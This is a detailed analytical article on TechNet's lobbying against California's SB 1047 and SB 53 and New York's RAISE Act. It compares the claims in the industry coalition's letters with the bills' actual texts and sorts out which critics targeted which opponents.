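# Criticism of TechNet's lobbying on AI safety bills

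## TechNet, its critics and the two charges

TechNet is a US trade association, funded by member companies to lobby on their behalf under its own name. TechNet's *2026 State Policy Principles* put its membership at more than 100 businesses, from startups to some of the best-known companies in the world, with over five million employees in total. Since 2024 it has opposed, or asked lawmakers to change, several state bills that aim to prevent catastrophes involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators and advocacy groups behind such bills have accused the technology lobby of blocking basic safety measures and of misdescribing what the bills would do. They were often referring to someone other than TechNet, so each critic's target has to be identified before the criticism can be judged.

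The dispute involves three bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take precautions against mass-casualty events and damage of $500 million or more. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act passed the state legislature in June 2025. The version Tech Brew (2025) described would have required large developers to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk.

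### Membership and methods

Linda Moore is TechNet's president and chief executive. Executives from member companies sit on its executive council. In April 2025, TechNet listed Aparna Bawa, chief operating officer of Zoom, as the council's chair. As of June 2026, it still listed Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and David Zapolsky, who holds the equivalent post at Amazon, as council members.

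Several AI developers have joined TechNet over the past few years. Its *Member Announcements* include OpenAI, then Anthropic and Cohere, and later Liquid AI and Runway. TechNet added Reflection in 2026. Garrison Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, an article for The Nation, also named Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta as members. The announcements record only arrivals, so they are weaker evidence of current membership than the council seats that Google and Amazon hold.

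When Cohere joined TechNet, Axios (2024) wrote that as companies grow and get drawn into debates in Congress, they look to a lobby for backing and for help to "fight off any bills they don't want".

TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* lists its lobbying tools: meetings with policymakers, letters, testimony at hearings, roundtables and fundraising events. TechNet also runs federal and state political action committees, which raise money and spend it on candidates. Eight regional directors cover the states, with contract lobbyists in the most important ones. According to the same page, the state team worked on 808 bills in 2025 and its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. TechNet does not define "prevailed" there. Most state bills never become law, regardless of who opposes them, so a group that mostly opposes bills could report a high success rate without changing many outcomes.

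Much of this work in Sacramento is documented. An organisation registers a position on a bill, and committee staff report it to the members who will vote. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists TechNet as "oppose unless amended", meaning it would drop its opposition if the bill's author made stated changes. Organisations also sign coalition letters, which several groups send together and one of them often drafts. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, led one against SB 1047 on 26 March 2024. Its policy advocate signed on behalf of eight organisations, with Dylan Hoffman listed for TechNet. TechNet is answerable for that letter, though its staff may not have written any of it. Once both chambers have passed a bill, opponents write to the governor to ask for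 a veto.

TechNet does not oppose every AI bill. In *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 presentation to New Mexico legislators, TechNet reported that it had ended up neutral on Texas's AI governance law, which bans certain intentional harmful uses. TechNet explained the principle behind that choice in the same slides, saying that lawmakers should rely on existing legal powers where they can and limit new restrictions to specific uses with a demonstrated risk of unacceptable harm. SB 1047 and SB 53 put duties on developers of powerful models regardless of the models' purpose, so a conflict with TechNet was likely from the start.

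### The critics

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the author of both SB 1047 and SB 53. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, while a sponsor is an outside group that backs it. Wiener had a lot at stake in the outcome. Lovely quotes someone who worked on SB 1047 and thought the senator had lost many relationships and political allies over it.

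Alex Bores, also a Democrat, sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, where a bill's sponsor is a legislator. When Tech Brew interviewed him in November 2025, he was running for Congress with AI as a main theme of his campaign, so a public fight with the industry was part of his candidacy too.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, formerly Encode Justice, as a youth movement on AI policy. It co-sponsored SB 1047 and then SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author openly sides with SB 1047's supporters, the Center was another of the bill's three co-sponsors. Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety, and xAI supported the bill. The blog reports that when opponents alleged a conflict of interest, he gave away about $20 million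 of equity in an AI company.

All of these critics were defending legislation they had written or sponsored, so their descriptions of it need checking against the text as much as TechNet's do.

### The two charges and how to test them

The first charge is that TechNet obstructed basic safety measures. Its registered positions and letters show whether it opposed a measure. Whether the measure was basic is harder to judge, but it can be compared with what the companies already did or had promised to do. When Encode AI announced its sponsorship of SB 53, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that the bill "codifies the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies". If he was right about a given provision, an industry group that fought it was resisting a legal duty to keep promises its own members had made. That resistance may be reasonable, since a legal duty adds penalties, but a complaint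 that the provision is unworkable would be hard to sustain.

TechNet's effect on SB 53 is hard to isolate. The committee's analysis of the bill lists changes that the bill's author made "to address opposition concerns", including dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis names TechNet among five organisations that opposed the bill or wanted it amended, but does not attribute any change to a particular organisation. Observers of lobbying can often show that a bill was scaled back under pressure, but they can seldom identify which group was responsible.

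The second charge, that TechNet misrepresented the bills, covers at least four different things, which critics and defenders tend to treat as one. The March 2024 coalition letter contains an example of each.

| Kind of claim | Example from the letter | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about the text | Developers would have to certify a model "safe from any possibility that it could be hazardous" | The words of the bill |
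| Legal reading | Developers must rule out hazards before training but can only test by training, so the bill stops them from training at all | How a court or regulator would construe the duty |
| Prediction | The bill would push developers into other states | Experience under the law |
| Policy disagreement | Liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm | Nothing in the text; it is a view about who should bear the cost |

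In the plain sense, only a false statement about a bill's text is misrepresentation. The example in the first row is false as a description of the bill, which asked developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. But the signatories quoted that wording in their next sentence, so overstatement is a better explanation than deceit. A legal reading is misleading if no competent lawyer would hold it, or if its proponents hide that others disagree. A prediction can also mislead if it rests on a mistake about the law. In response to predictions that developers would leave California, Lovely argued that SB 1047 applied to anyone doing business there, so a developer that moved its offices to Texas would gain nothing unless it also gave up its Californian customers. A policy disagreement cannot be a misrepresentation, even if it is self-interested.

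The letter addressed SB 1047 as it stood on 20 March 2024, when the definition of a covered model, meaning a model the bill would regulate, did not yet include a minimum training cost. Wiener later announced a threshold of $100 million. A complaint about small developers that was fair in March could be wrong by summer, so a critic who checks the letter against the final bill will find apparent errors in claims that were correct when the signatories made them.

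### Whom the criticism names

Very little of the published criticism names TechNet. In the summer of 2024, Senator Scott Wiener published a letter criticizing the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) for what Fortune (2024) quotes him as calling "inaccurate, inflammatory" statements about SB 1047. His office's statement after the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, described a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" in general. Wiener did mention TechNet at a town hall on the bill, according to Transformer's report *Wiener*. Responding to people who suspected large technology companies of having drafted SB 1047, he accurately cited TechNet's opposition as evidence that the companies had not been "cheerleading" for the bill, and did not accuse TechNet of anything.

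The other critics also mainly targeted parties other than TechNet. Fox News reported that Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech for Governor Kathy Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act. Calvin's best-known accusation, covered by Fortune (2025), was that OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate Encode and other critics. Astral Codex Ten called a16z's campaign dishonest and blamed the veto on wealthy donors close to Newsom, mentioning trade groups only in a list of opponents. Statements by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or committee testimony may include direct accusations against TechNet. On the published record, though, the charge of misrepresentation applies to TechNet mainly by association, because it shared arguments with the firms the critics did name.

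### Letting the association speak

Lovely's article is the exception, because it names TechNet and makes a criticism specific to trade associations. He writes that the heads of the leading AI companies have said that human-level AI could arrive within five years and might lead to human extinction, and that they have asked governments to regulate it. But when a legislature took up SB 1047, none of the major companies supported it. Google and Meta opposed it outright, while others were "more circumspect, letting trade associations speak for them" or asking for a weaker bill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill. A company could therefore keep its reputation for welcoming regulation while an organisation it helped fund worked against the bill.

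Lovely also criticizes the argument, made by TechNet and other associations, that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" and that California should wait for national standards. He objects that they did not mention Republicans' promises to block federal legislation and to reverse President Biden's executive order on AI, which was to produce those standards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, so Lovely was right that the federal alternative was fragile. He accuses TechNet here of an omission, which is a lesser charge than the outright lying he accuses a16z of.

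The facts fit the claim about silent members less neatly than Lovely's article suggests. Of the six TechNet members he names, Google and Meta had publicly opposed the bill, and Anthropic had sent its own letter offering support if the bill's author made extensive changes. OpenAI fits the claim best. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned of "lights out for all of us", and for a time in 2024 the company took no public position on the bill while belonging to an association that opposed it. In August, however, an OpenAI spokeswoman came out against the bill, and Lovely updated his article to include this. He does not report the views of the other two members, Amazon and Apple, or quote their leaders asking for regulation.

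The natural reply is that a company need not share every position of an association it belongs to. TechNet gives that reply some force by its sheer breadth. Its members have included StubHub, Strava and the College Board, and its state programme covers eleven areas, taxation, procurement and autonomous vehicles among them. A firm might join for any of these and disagree about AI safety. Anthropic did disagree, and openly: Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three days before the hearing for which committee staff listed TechNet as opposed unless amended. (Staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments.)

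But Anthropic's example also weakens the reply as a defence of other members. If a member can contradict TechNet in public, one that favours regulation but stays silent has chosen to do so, and its name still helps the lobby. When OpenAI and Scale AI joined, TechNet quoted Moore as saying that their membership "further strengthens our position as the leading U.S. organization working with lawmakers" on AI regulation. TechNet also tells prospective members that it advocates "member-endorsed positions", without explaining how many members must endorse one or what happens to those who object. Neither TechNet nor its members seem to have said publicly how it decided its position on SB 1047 or SB 53, so outsiders cannot tell whether a quiet member pressed for opposition, went along with it or argued against it and lost.

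Companies that strongly object to a trade association's lobbying can leave it. In September 2026 Anthropic quit a different association, the Information Technology Industry Council, after the council sent Congress a letter urging it to drop three chip-export bills that Anthropic supported, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). A council spokesperson called its stance the "broad consensus position" of its members, which still included Anthropic when the letter was sent. Axios reported no similar departure from TechNet.

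## California's SB 1047: what the letters said and what the bill said

TechNet signed three coalition letters against SB 1047 in 2024. The first went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March with eight signatories, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which published a copy (CCIA, 2024). The second went to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May with ten signatories, and the Software and Information Industry Association published it (SIIA, 2024). The third, led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), asked Governor Newsom on 6 September to veto the bill and had fourteen signatories. The same Chamber advocate signed all three letters for the coalition and reused much of the wording, while the legislature kept amending the bill.

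### What the bill required

The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined two kinds of covered model. The first was a new model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The second was a covered model fine-tuned, or trained further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the threshold for new models at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

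The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass-casualty weapons, as well as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by a loosely supervised AI model if these led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included other harms of comparable severity. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

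The attorney general could sue for violations. If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million or $30 million, plus damages.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, argued for guardrails in its submission to the Assembly committee and promised help for academics and startups. The bill was to provide that help through CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

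### How the bill changed

Early versions centred on a "positive safety determination". The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), as introduced on 7 February, required a developer to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. If it could, it certified the finding under penalty of perjury and avoided most other duties. Otherwise, it had to put safeguards in place before training the model.

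In April, Wiener made this determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". By 5 June the standard was "reasonable assurance", which under the bill did not mean full or practical certainty. The Assembly privacy committee then abolished the exemption and made audits mandatory. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The August amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, and removed the penalty of perjury.

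Amendments also narrowed enforcement at Anthropic's request. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, calls this the most significant amendment, because the attorney general could no longer sue before harm was imminent. The final text places that limit on civil penalties but lists injunctions without it.

### Must developers guarantee safety?

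The March letter said developers must certify a model "safe from any possibility" of hazard. This was a false paraphrase of the "reasonably exclude" standard, which the letter also quoted. The standard was still demanding, because it extended to models that "may come close" to a hazardous capability and required a "reasonable margin for safety" that the bill did not define.

By September the coalition had less excuse, because the bill now required developers to take reasonable care. The California Chamber of Commerce and its co-signatories still accused it of "demanding unrealistic guarantees" and referred to guarantees three more times. They quoted the new standard, so they knew about it. They asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if a developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm".

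AGORA's copy of the bill prohibited release only when the risk was unreasonable. It also listed factors for judging a developer's care, including the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. A developer could do well on every factor and someone could still misuse its model, so the claim about guarantees was false in September too. But in June the Assembly committee's staff, who praised the bill, had also spoken of guarantees, writing that a developer was "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of its model against a large amount of fine-tuning by others.

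### Must developers prove safety before training?

The March letter argued that developers could not train a model before ruling out hazards, which it called a "perpetual catch-22". The legislature replied directly to this argument.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the hearing on 2 April, quotes this passage and rejects it. The bill required a developer to "determine whether it can make" the determination, and a developer that could not was free to train under safeguards. Staff expected most developers to be in that position. The bill did forbid training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but it did not require a developer to prove the model safe before training. The coalition's claim was false. TechNet had signed the letter that staff were answering, although they attributed it to "the coalition in opposition"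 and not to TechNet.

The coalition left the passage out of the May letter. The California Chamber of Commerce later used it again to argue against the limited duty exemption, in a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's June analysis. The analysis does not list that letter's signatories, so the letter is not evidence against TechNet. This time staff partly agreed, accepting that developers could not sensibly assess a model that did not yet exist, and the committee removed the exemption. Although the Chamber was right that the exemption was unworkable before training, its claim that the bill prevented training was still wrong.

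### Would developers face criminal liability?

The coalition's March letter warned of "potentially criminal liability", which was accurate at the time. The bill required developers to certify some documents under penalty of perjury, and the official digest of the introduced version said that the bill expanded the scope of that crime. But the coalition added that the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain", which implied that an honest mistake could be criminal. As Brookings explains, a person commits perjury in California only if they state something they know to be false. The March version of the bill also protected developers who made good-faith errors, if they reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until they complied.

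After the August amendments, lying in these documents carried only civil liability. In September, the coalition acknowledged the change and dropped the claim. Y Combinator had gone much further, promoting the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener's reply that "good faith mistakes are not perjury" was addressed to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, not TechNet.

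### Are developers liable for what others build?

In September the coalition wrote that the bill "holds developers liable for any potential harm" from models built on theirs, regardless of what third parties did. The coalition compared this to making an engine's designer automatically liable for any dangerous vehicle that someone later built around it.

The letters were wrong to say "any potential harm" and "automatically". The bill's final text required developers to take reasonable care, and its definition of critical harm excluded harms that a developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. It also treated a company as a developer, with its own duties, if the company's fine-tuning of a model exceeded the bill's thresholds.

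The underlying complaint had merit, though. The duty of care extended to some modified copies that the original developer no longer controlled. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility. The drafting was muddled. Read literally, the final definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, but the safety protocol still had to address the risks of modification, whatever it cost.

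The Assembly committee's staff raised the same problem. Responsibility passed from the original developer to the fine-tuner only after the fine-tuner had used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training run. Staff cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, roughly 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Staff doubted that a developer could ensure safety across so wide a range of modifications. The committee responded by letting a state body revise the threshold from 2027, so the problem remained in the bill that reached Newsom. Without its exaggerations, the coalition's claim is arguable.

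### Does the shutdown duty prevent open release?

The coalition also wrote in March that developers would have to build "full shutdown capabilities" into their models, and that this would impede open-source release. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded.

Brookings says that early versions "unambiguously required developer control", but the wording of the February bill was looser. Under it, a shutdown covered all copies on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person", without saying which person. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described the duty in the March version as the ability to stop all copies on all computers and storage devices, so the coalition's reading was at least arguable.

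The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but left the words "a covered model" unqualified, which Brookings concedes was ambiguous. On 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) nevertheless told Representative Zoe Lofgren, a critic of the bill, that it clearly excluded models outside the developer's possession. That was the intention, but the text was not clear on this until it was amended later that month.

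In September the coalition still complained of "kill switches", but it based its argument about open-source models on liability, which was a better argument. Brookings notes that someone could strip the safeguards from current open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions. In that case, the bill would have discouraged open release even without a shutdown duty, although existing negligence law might have had a similar effect.

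### Does the bill reach beyond large developers?

The September letter claimed in a heading that SB 1047 "is not limited to large developers". This was false as a description of developers' duties, because the bill placed none on a company below the cost thresholds. The coalition had a stronger case in March, before Wiener added the cost threshold, because the bill then also covered models with performance similar to that of a model above the computing threshold. Senate staff agreed that this definition "suffers from a lack of clarity".

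Under the September heading, the coalition argued instead that startups, researchers and academics build on models that large companies release, and would suffer if those companies released less. The bill's supporters usually answered this prediction about indirect effects by pointing to the $100 million threshold, which shows only that small firms would have had no direct duties.

Two smaller errors in the September letter suggest that its drafters did not check the bill's final text closely. The letter quoted a requirement that cluster operators predict whether a customer intends to "deploy a covered model", wording the coalition had carried over from its earlier letters. The legislature had changed "deploy" to "train" in June. The letter also listed "automated phishing campaigns" among the critical harms, without mentioning that a campaign would count only if it caused mass casualties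 or at least $500 million of damage.

### Whom the rebuttals name

Brookings identifies four misrepresentations by the bill's opponents, and attributes none of them to TechNet.

| Subject | Opponents discussed by Brookings |
|---|---|
| Degree of confidence in safety | Caltech researchers |
| Meaning of perjury | Y Combinator |
| Scope of the shutdown duty | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, with the reservation that the text was ambiguous |
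| Size of the developers affected | Li, the trade group Chamber of Progress and Andreessen Horowitz |

The coalition letters touch on all four subjects, usually in milder language. Brookings' criticism on the first also applies to TechNet, because its coalition made the same error. The coalition never made as strong a claim about perjury as Y Combinator did.

Brookings also accepts that opponents had identified "real problems with the bill". In the version of 16 May, for example, a company could keep altering someone else's model without ever taking over liability for it. But Brookings thinks misrepresentation probably helped remove the reasonable assurance standard, leaving a bill with less rigorous safety requirements. It offers no evidence of legislators' motives, and the new standard had the advantage of centuries of case law.

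The Assembly committee came closer to linking TechNet to the charge. In its June analysis, the committee wrote that the bill had generated "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception", and soon afterwards listed TechNet among the trade associations opposed to the bill. It did not say who was responsible for the misconception.

The sponsors' statements after the veto, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, do not mention TechNet either. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" without blaming any lobby. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" as a whole.

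### The argument from innovation

The coalition's economic case was stronger than its account of the bill's text. It argued that vague duties create legal uncertainty, which raises compliance costs, and that penalties tied to the cost of training make mistakes expensive. It predicted that developers would respond by releasing fewer models openly or moving training out of California. Startups would lose access to the models they build on, and cloud customers unwilling to hand over personal data would turn to foreign providers. Investors would regard California as hostile and fund other technology hubs, and the state would lose tax revenue from AI companies and every industry that uses AI. Rival countries with looser rules would gain an advantage, while Californian companies would be less able to build defences against dangerous models from abroad.

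The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff supported parts of this argument. They found the developers' obligations "arguably overly vague" and noted that the bill used "reasonable" in so many places that its meaning was in doubt. Federal guidance on testing was also unfinished, so developers would have had to commit to protocols before they knew what regulators considered good practice.

Brookings replies that developers already owe reasonable care under negligence law, so the bill mostly clarified an existing duty. That weakens the argument about liability, but the bill would also have added audits, published protocols and annual compliance statements, all of which cost money. Wiener, like Lovely, argued that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, and added that opponents had wrongly predicted an exodus over California's data privacy law. His answer does not address the possibility that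 companies would stay and release fewer open models.

The coalition gave no figure for compliance costs. In May it estimated that the bill would cost the state "tens of millions of dollars", in a passage that covered both new public bodies and lost tax revenue. In September it gave the same figure for lost tax revenue alone. It showed no calculation either time, and its predictions can't be tested against experience because the bill never took effect.

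### The veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. Newsom (2024) vetoed the final version on 29 September. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

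The coalition had argued since March, as Newsom later did, that size is a poor measure of risk and that the state should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. Many other opponents made the same arguments, so the overlap does not show that TechNet or its allies persuaded him. He did not repeat the coalition's claims about guarantees, criminal liability or shutdowns. He also rejected its view that California should leave the matter to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

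Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend it.

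## California's 2025 bills: SB 53 on frontier models and AB 1064 on chatbots

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led this Working Group, which published its final report in June 2025. The report covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models. In July, Wiener amended SB 53 to put many of the report's recommendations into law. TechNet and the bill's supporters both cited the report to support their positions, so it is useful for checking their claims.

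### What SB 53 requires

The law defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The two have different duties, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for the 11 September hearing.

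| Duty | Large frontier developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes, including summaries of risk assessments | Yes, but only basic facts such as release date and intended uses |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of models | Yes | No |
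| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel | Yes |

The framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

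SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers define their own protocols, publish them "and then they will have to follow them". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

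### The joint letter

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) explained their "oppose unless amended" position in a joint letter. They wrote it after Wiener narrowed the bill on 5 September, and thanked him for "meaningful improvements". In the passages quoted in the committee's analysis, they objected to who had to publish a safety framework, what else developers had to disclose, and what would happen if developers failed to comply, but not to safety frameworks in principle.

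The organisations wanted the bill to regulate models by risk instead of by the developer's size. This was their best-supported objection. They accurately quoted the Working Group, which had called developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because a small company can build a powerful model. But they also incorrectly wrote that SB 53 covered models above the computing threshold "only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still had to report incidents, publish basic information and protect whistleblowers.

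The request to cover small developers was consistent with the same organisations' earlier letters, as they noted in the joint letter, because they had already argued that size is a poor measure of risk. But it was in tension with their 2024 warning that SB 1047 would hurt startups, since extending SB 53's full duties to small developers would have imposed some of the same costs on them. The organisations asked for a "risk-based framework for all frontier models", but the quoted passages don't specify how the state would identify the risky ones or whether small developers would get lighter duties.

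**Downstream developers.** The letter asked Wiener to make clear that a frontier developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. This mattered much less than under SB 1047, because SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that others cause with their models. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. But the request was still reasonable, because a developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, and it is not obvious whether that includes a copy that a stranger has downloaded and altered.

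SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The organisations called reporting every three months unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. They did not mention that a developer may propose another reasonable schedule, or that the bill keeps the summaries out of public records and restricts access to officials who need them. They also claimed that the Working Group had warned against "this level of disclosure", but the passage they quoted as proof is about publishing specific vulnerabilities before anyone has fixed them, not sending a confidential summary to one agency.

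The organisations argued in their letter that existing law already protected employees who raise concerns about AI safety, but the Working Group had found that many existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who reveals that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have no protection. The organisations acknowledged in the same letter that existing laws are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal".

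The organisations also called the bill's test, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, inherently subjective. This is inconsistent with their argument a few lines earlier, where they cited federal protection for employees who report "substantial and specific dangers" as a reason the state didn't need a new law.

### The million-dollar paperwork error

The joint letter misdescribes SB 53 as imposing "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and $1 million is the maximum. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue can owe it, so the maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a developer's revenue, although a developer could owe more than one penalty for several violations.

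The organisations had a better argument for a 60-day right to cure than presenting the maximum penalty as the punishment for a clerical error. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had proposed three levels of penalty. The lowest was for developers that unknowingly broke the rules and endangered nobody, for example by publishing a report late, and it would have given them 30 days to fix the problem before any penalty applied. By September the bill had a single, much lower maximum and no such grace period. A developer that filed late could in theory owe money without first having a chance to correct the mistake, so the request addressed a real gap.

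They also objected that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. The bill already allowed for this, because the first report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for reporting.

### Who can take credit for the cuts

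The committee's September analysis lists thirteen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The largest changes do not closely match the joint letter.

| Change to the bill | Position in the joint letter |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 dropped | Not discussed in the quoted passages |
| Revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | Opposed to revenue thresholds |
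| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | Still too high |
| Contractors removed from whistleblower protection | Opposed to special whistleblower rules for AI |
| Assessments of internal risks made confidential | Safeguards still too weak |

The letter came after these changes, so it shows what TechNet still wanted but is poor evidence of what it had already won. It mentions an earlier letter of 12 July, which may have asked for some of the changes. It also thanks Wiener for reducing the detail required in frameworks and transparency reports, which suggests that he had met at least one earlier request.

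The higher revenue threshold is the hardest change to credit to TechNet, because it exempted more companies from the main duties while TechNet was complaining about such exemptions. The original $100 million figure came from an Anthropic proposal, and the committee adopted it to spare startups.

Other parties also pressed for changes. Nine organisations had registered as opposed or opposed unless amended, and one of them, the Business Software Alliance (2025), had sent a letter against the bill in August. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) links to a Politico report whose headline, as it appears in the link, mentions apparent input from OpenAI and others in the September amendments. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". TechNet's influence on the result is therefore unknown,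 and it did not get everything it wanted. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the enacted law has the same 15-day deadline, $1 million maximum and special whistleblower rules that TechNet had opposed.

Removing the audit requirement weakened the bill more than any other change. Committee staff had argued in July that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves honestly without outside checks, any more than a teacher would let students grade their own exams. The Working Group had called third-party risk assessment "essential". Stakeholders fairly objected that few qualified AI auditors existed, but the committee had already responded by delaying the requirement until 2030. Removing contractors from whistleblower protection weakened outside checks further, because it excluded the external testers most likely to notice that a developer was ignoring its own framework.

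### The case for SB 53

Encode AI (2025), one of SB 53's three sponsors, said in July that the bill would turn voluntary commitments by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into binding requirements. In an August letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Encode AI (2025) and its allies said the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies" and require little of large ones beyond what they already did. They argued that the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe far outweighed the cost to the state, and that penalties would more than cover enforcement costs.

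By September the supporters had shifted to comparing AI with social media. In a letter asking Newsom to sign, Encode AI (2025), the youth group Design It For Us and others wrote that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new, and that many of the same companies were now leading AI development. Whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, might have come forward years earlier if the law had protected them.

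The supporters' September letter also contained errors. The claim about smaller companies was true in August, but the September amendments gave basic duties to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, and the letter still described the bill as covering only the very largest companies. It also said in one place that developers would report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and in another that they would report to the attorney general, as an earlier version had required. TechNet's coalition had made the same kind of copying error in its letters on SB 1047.

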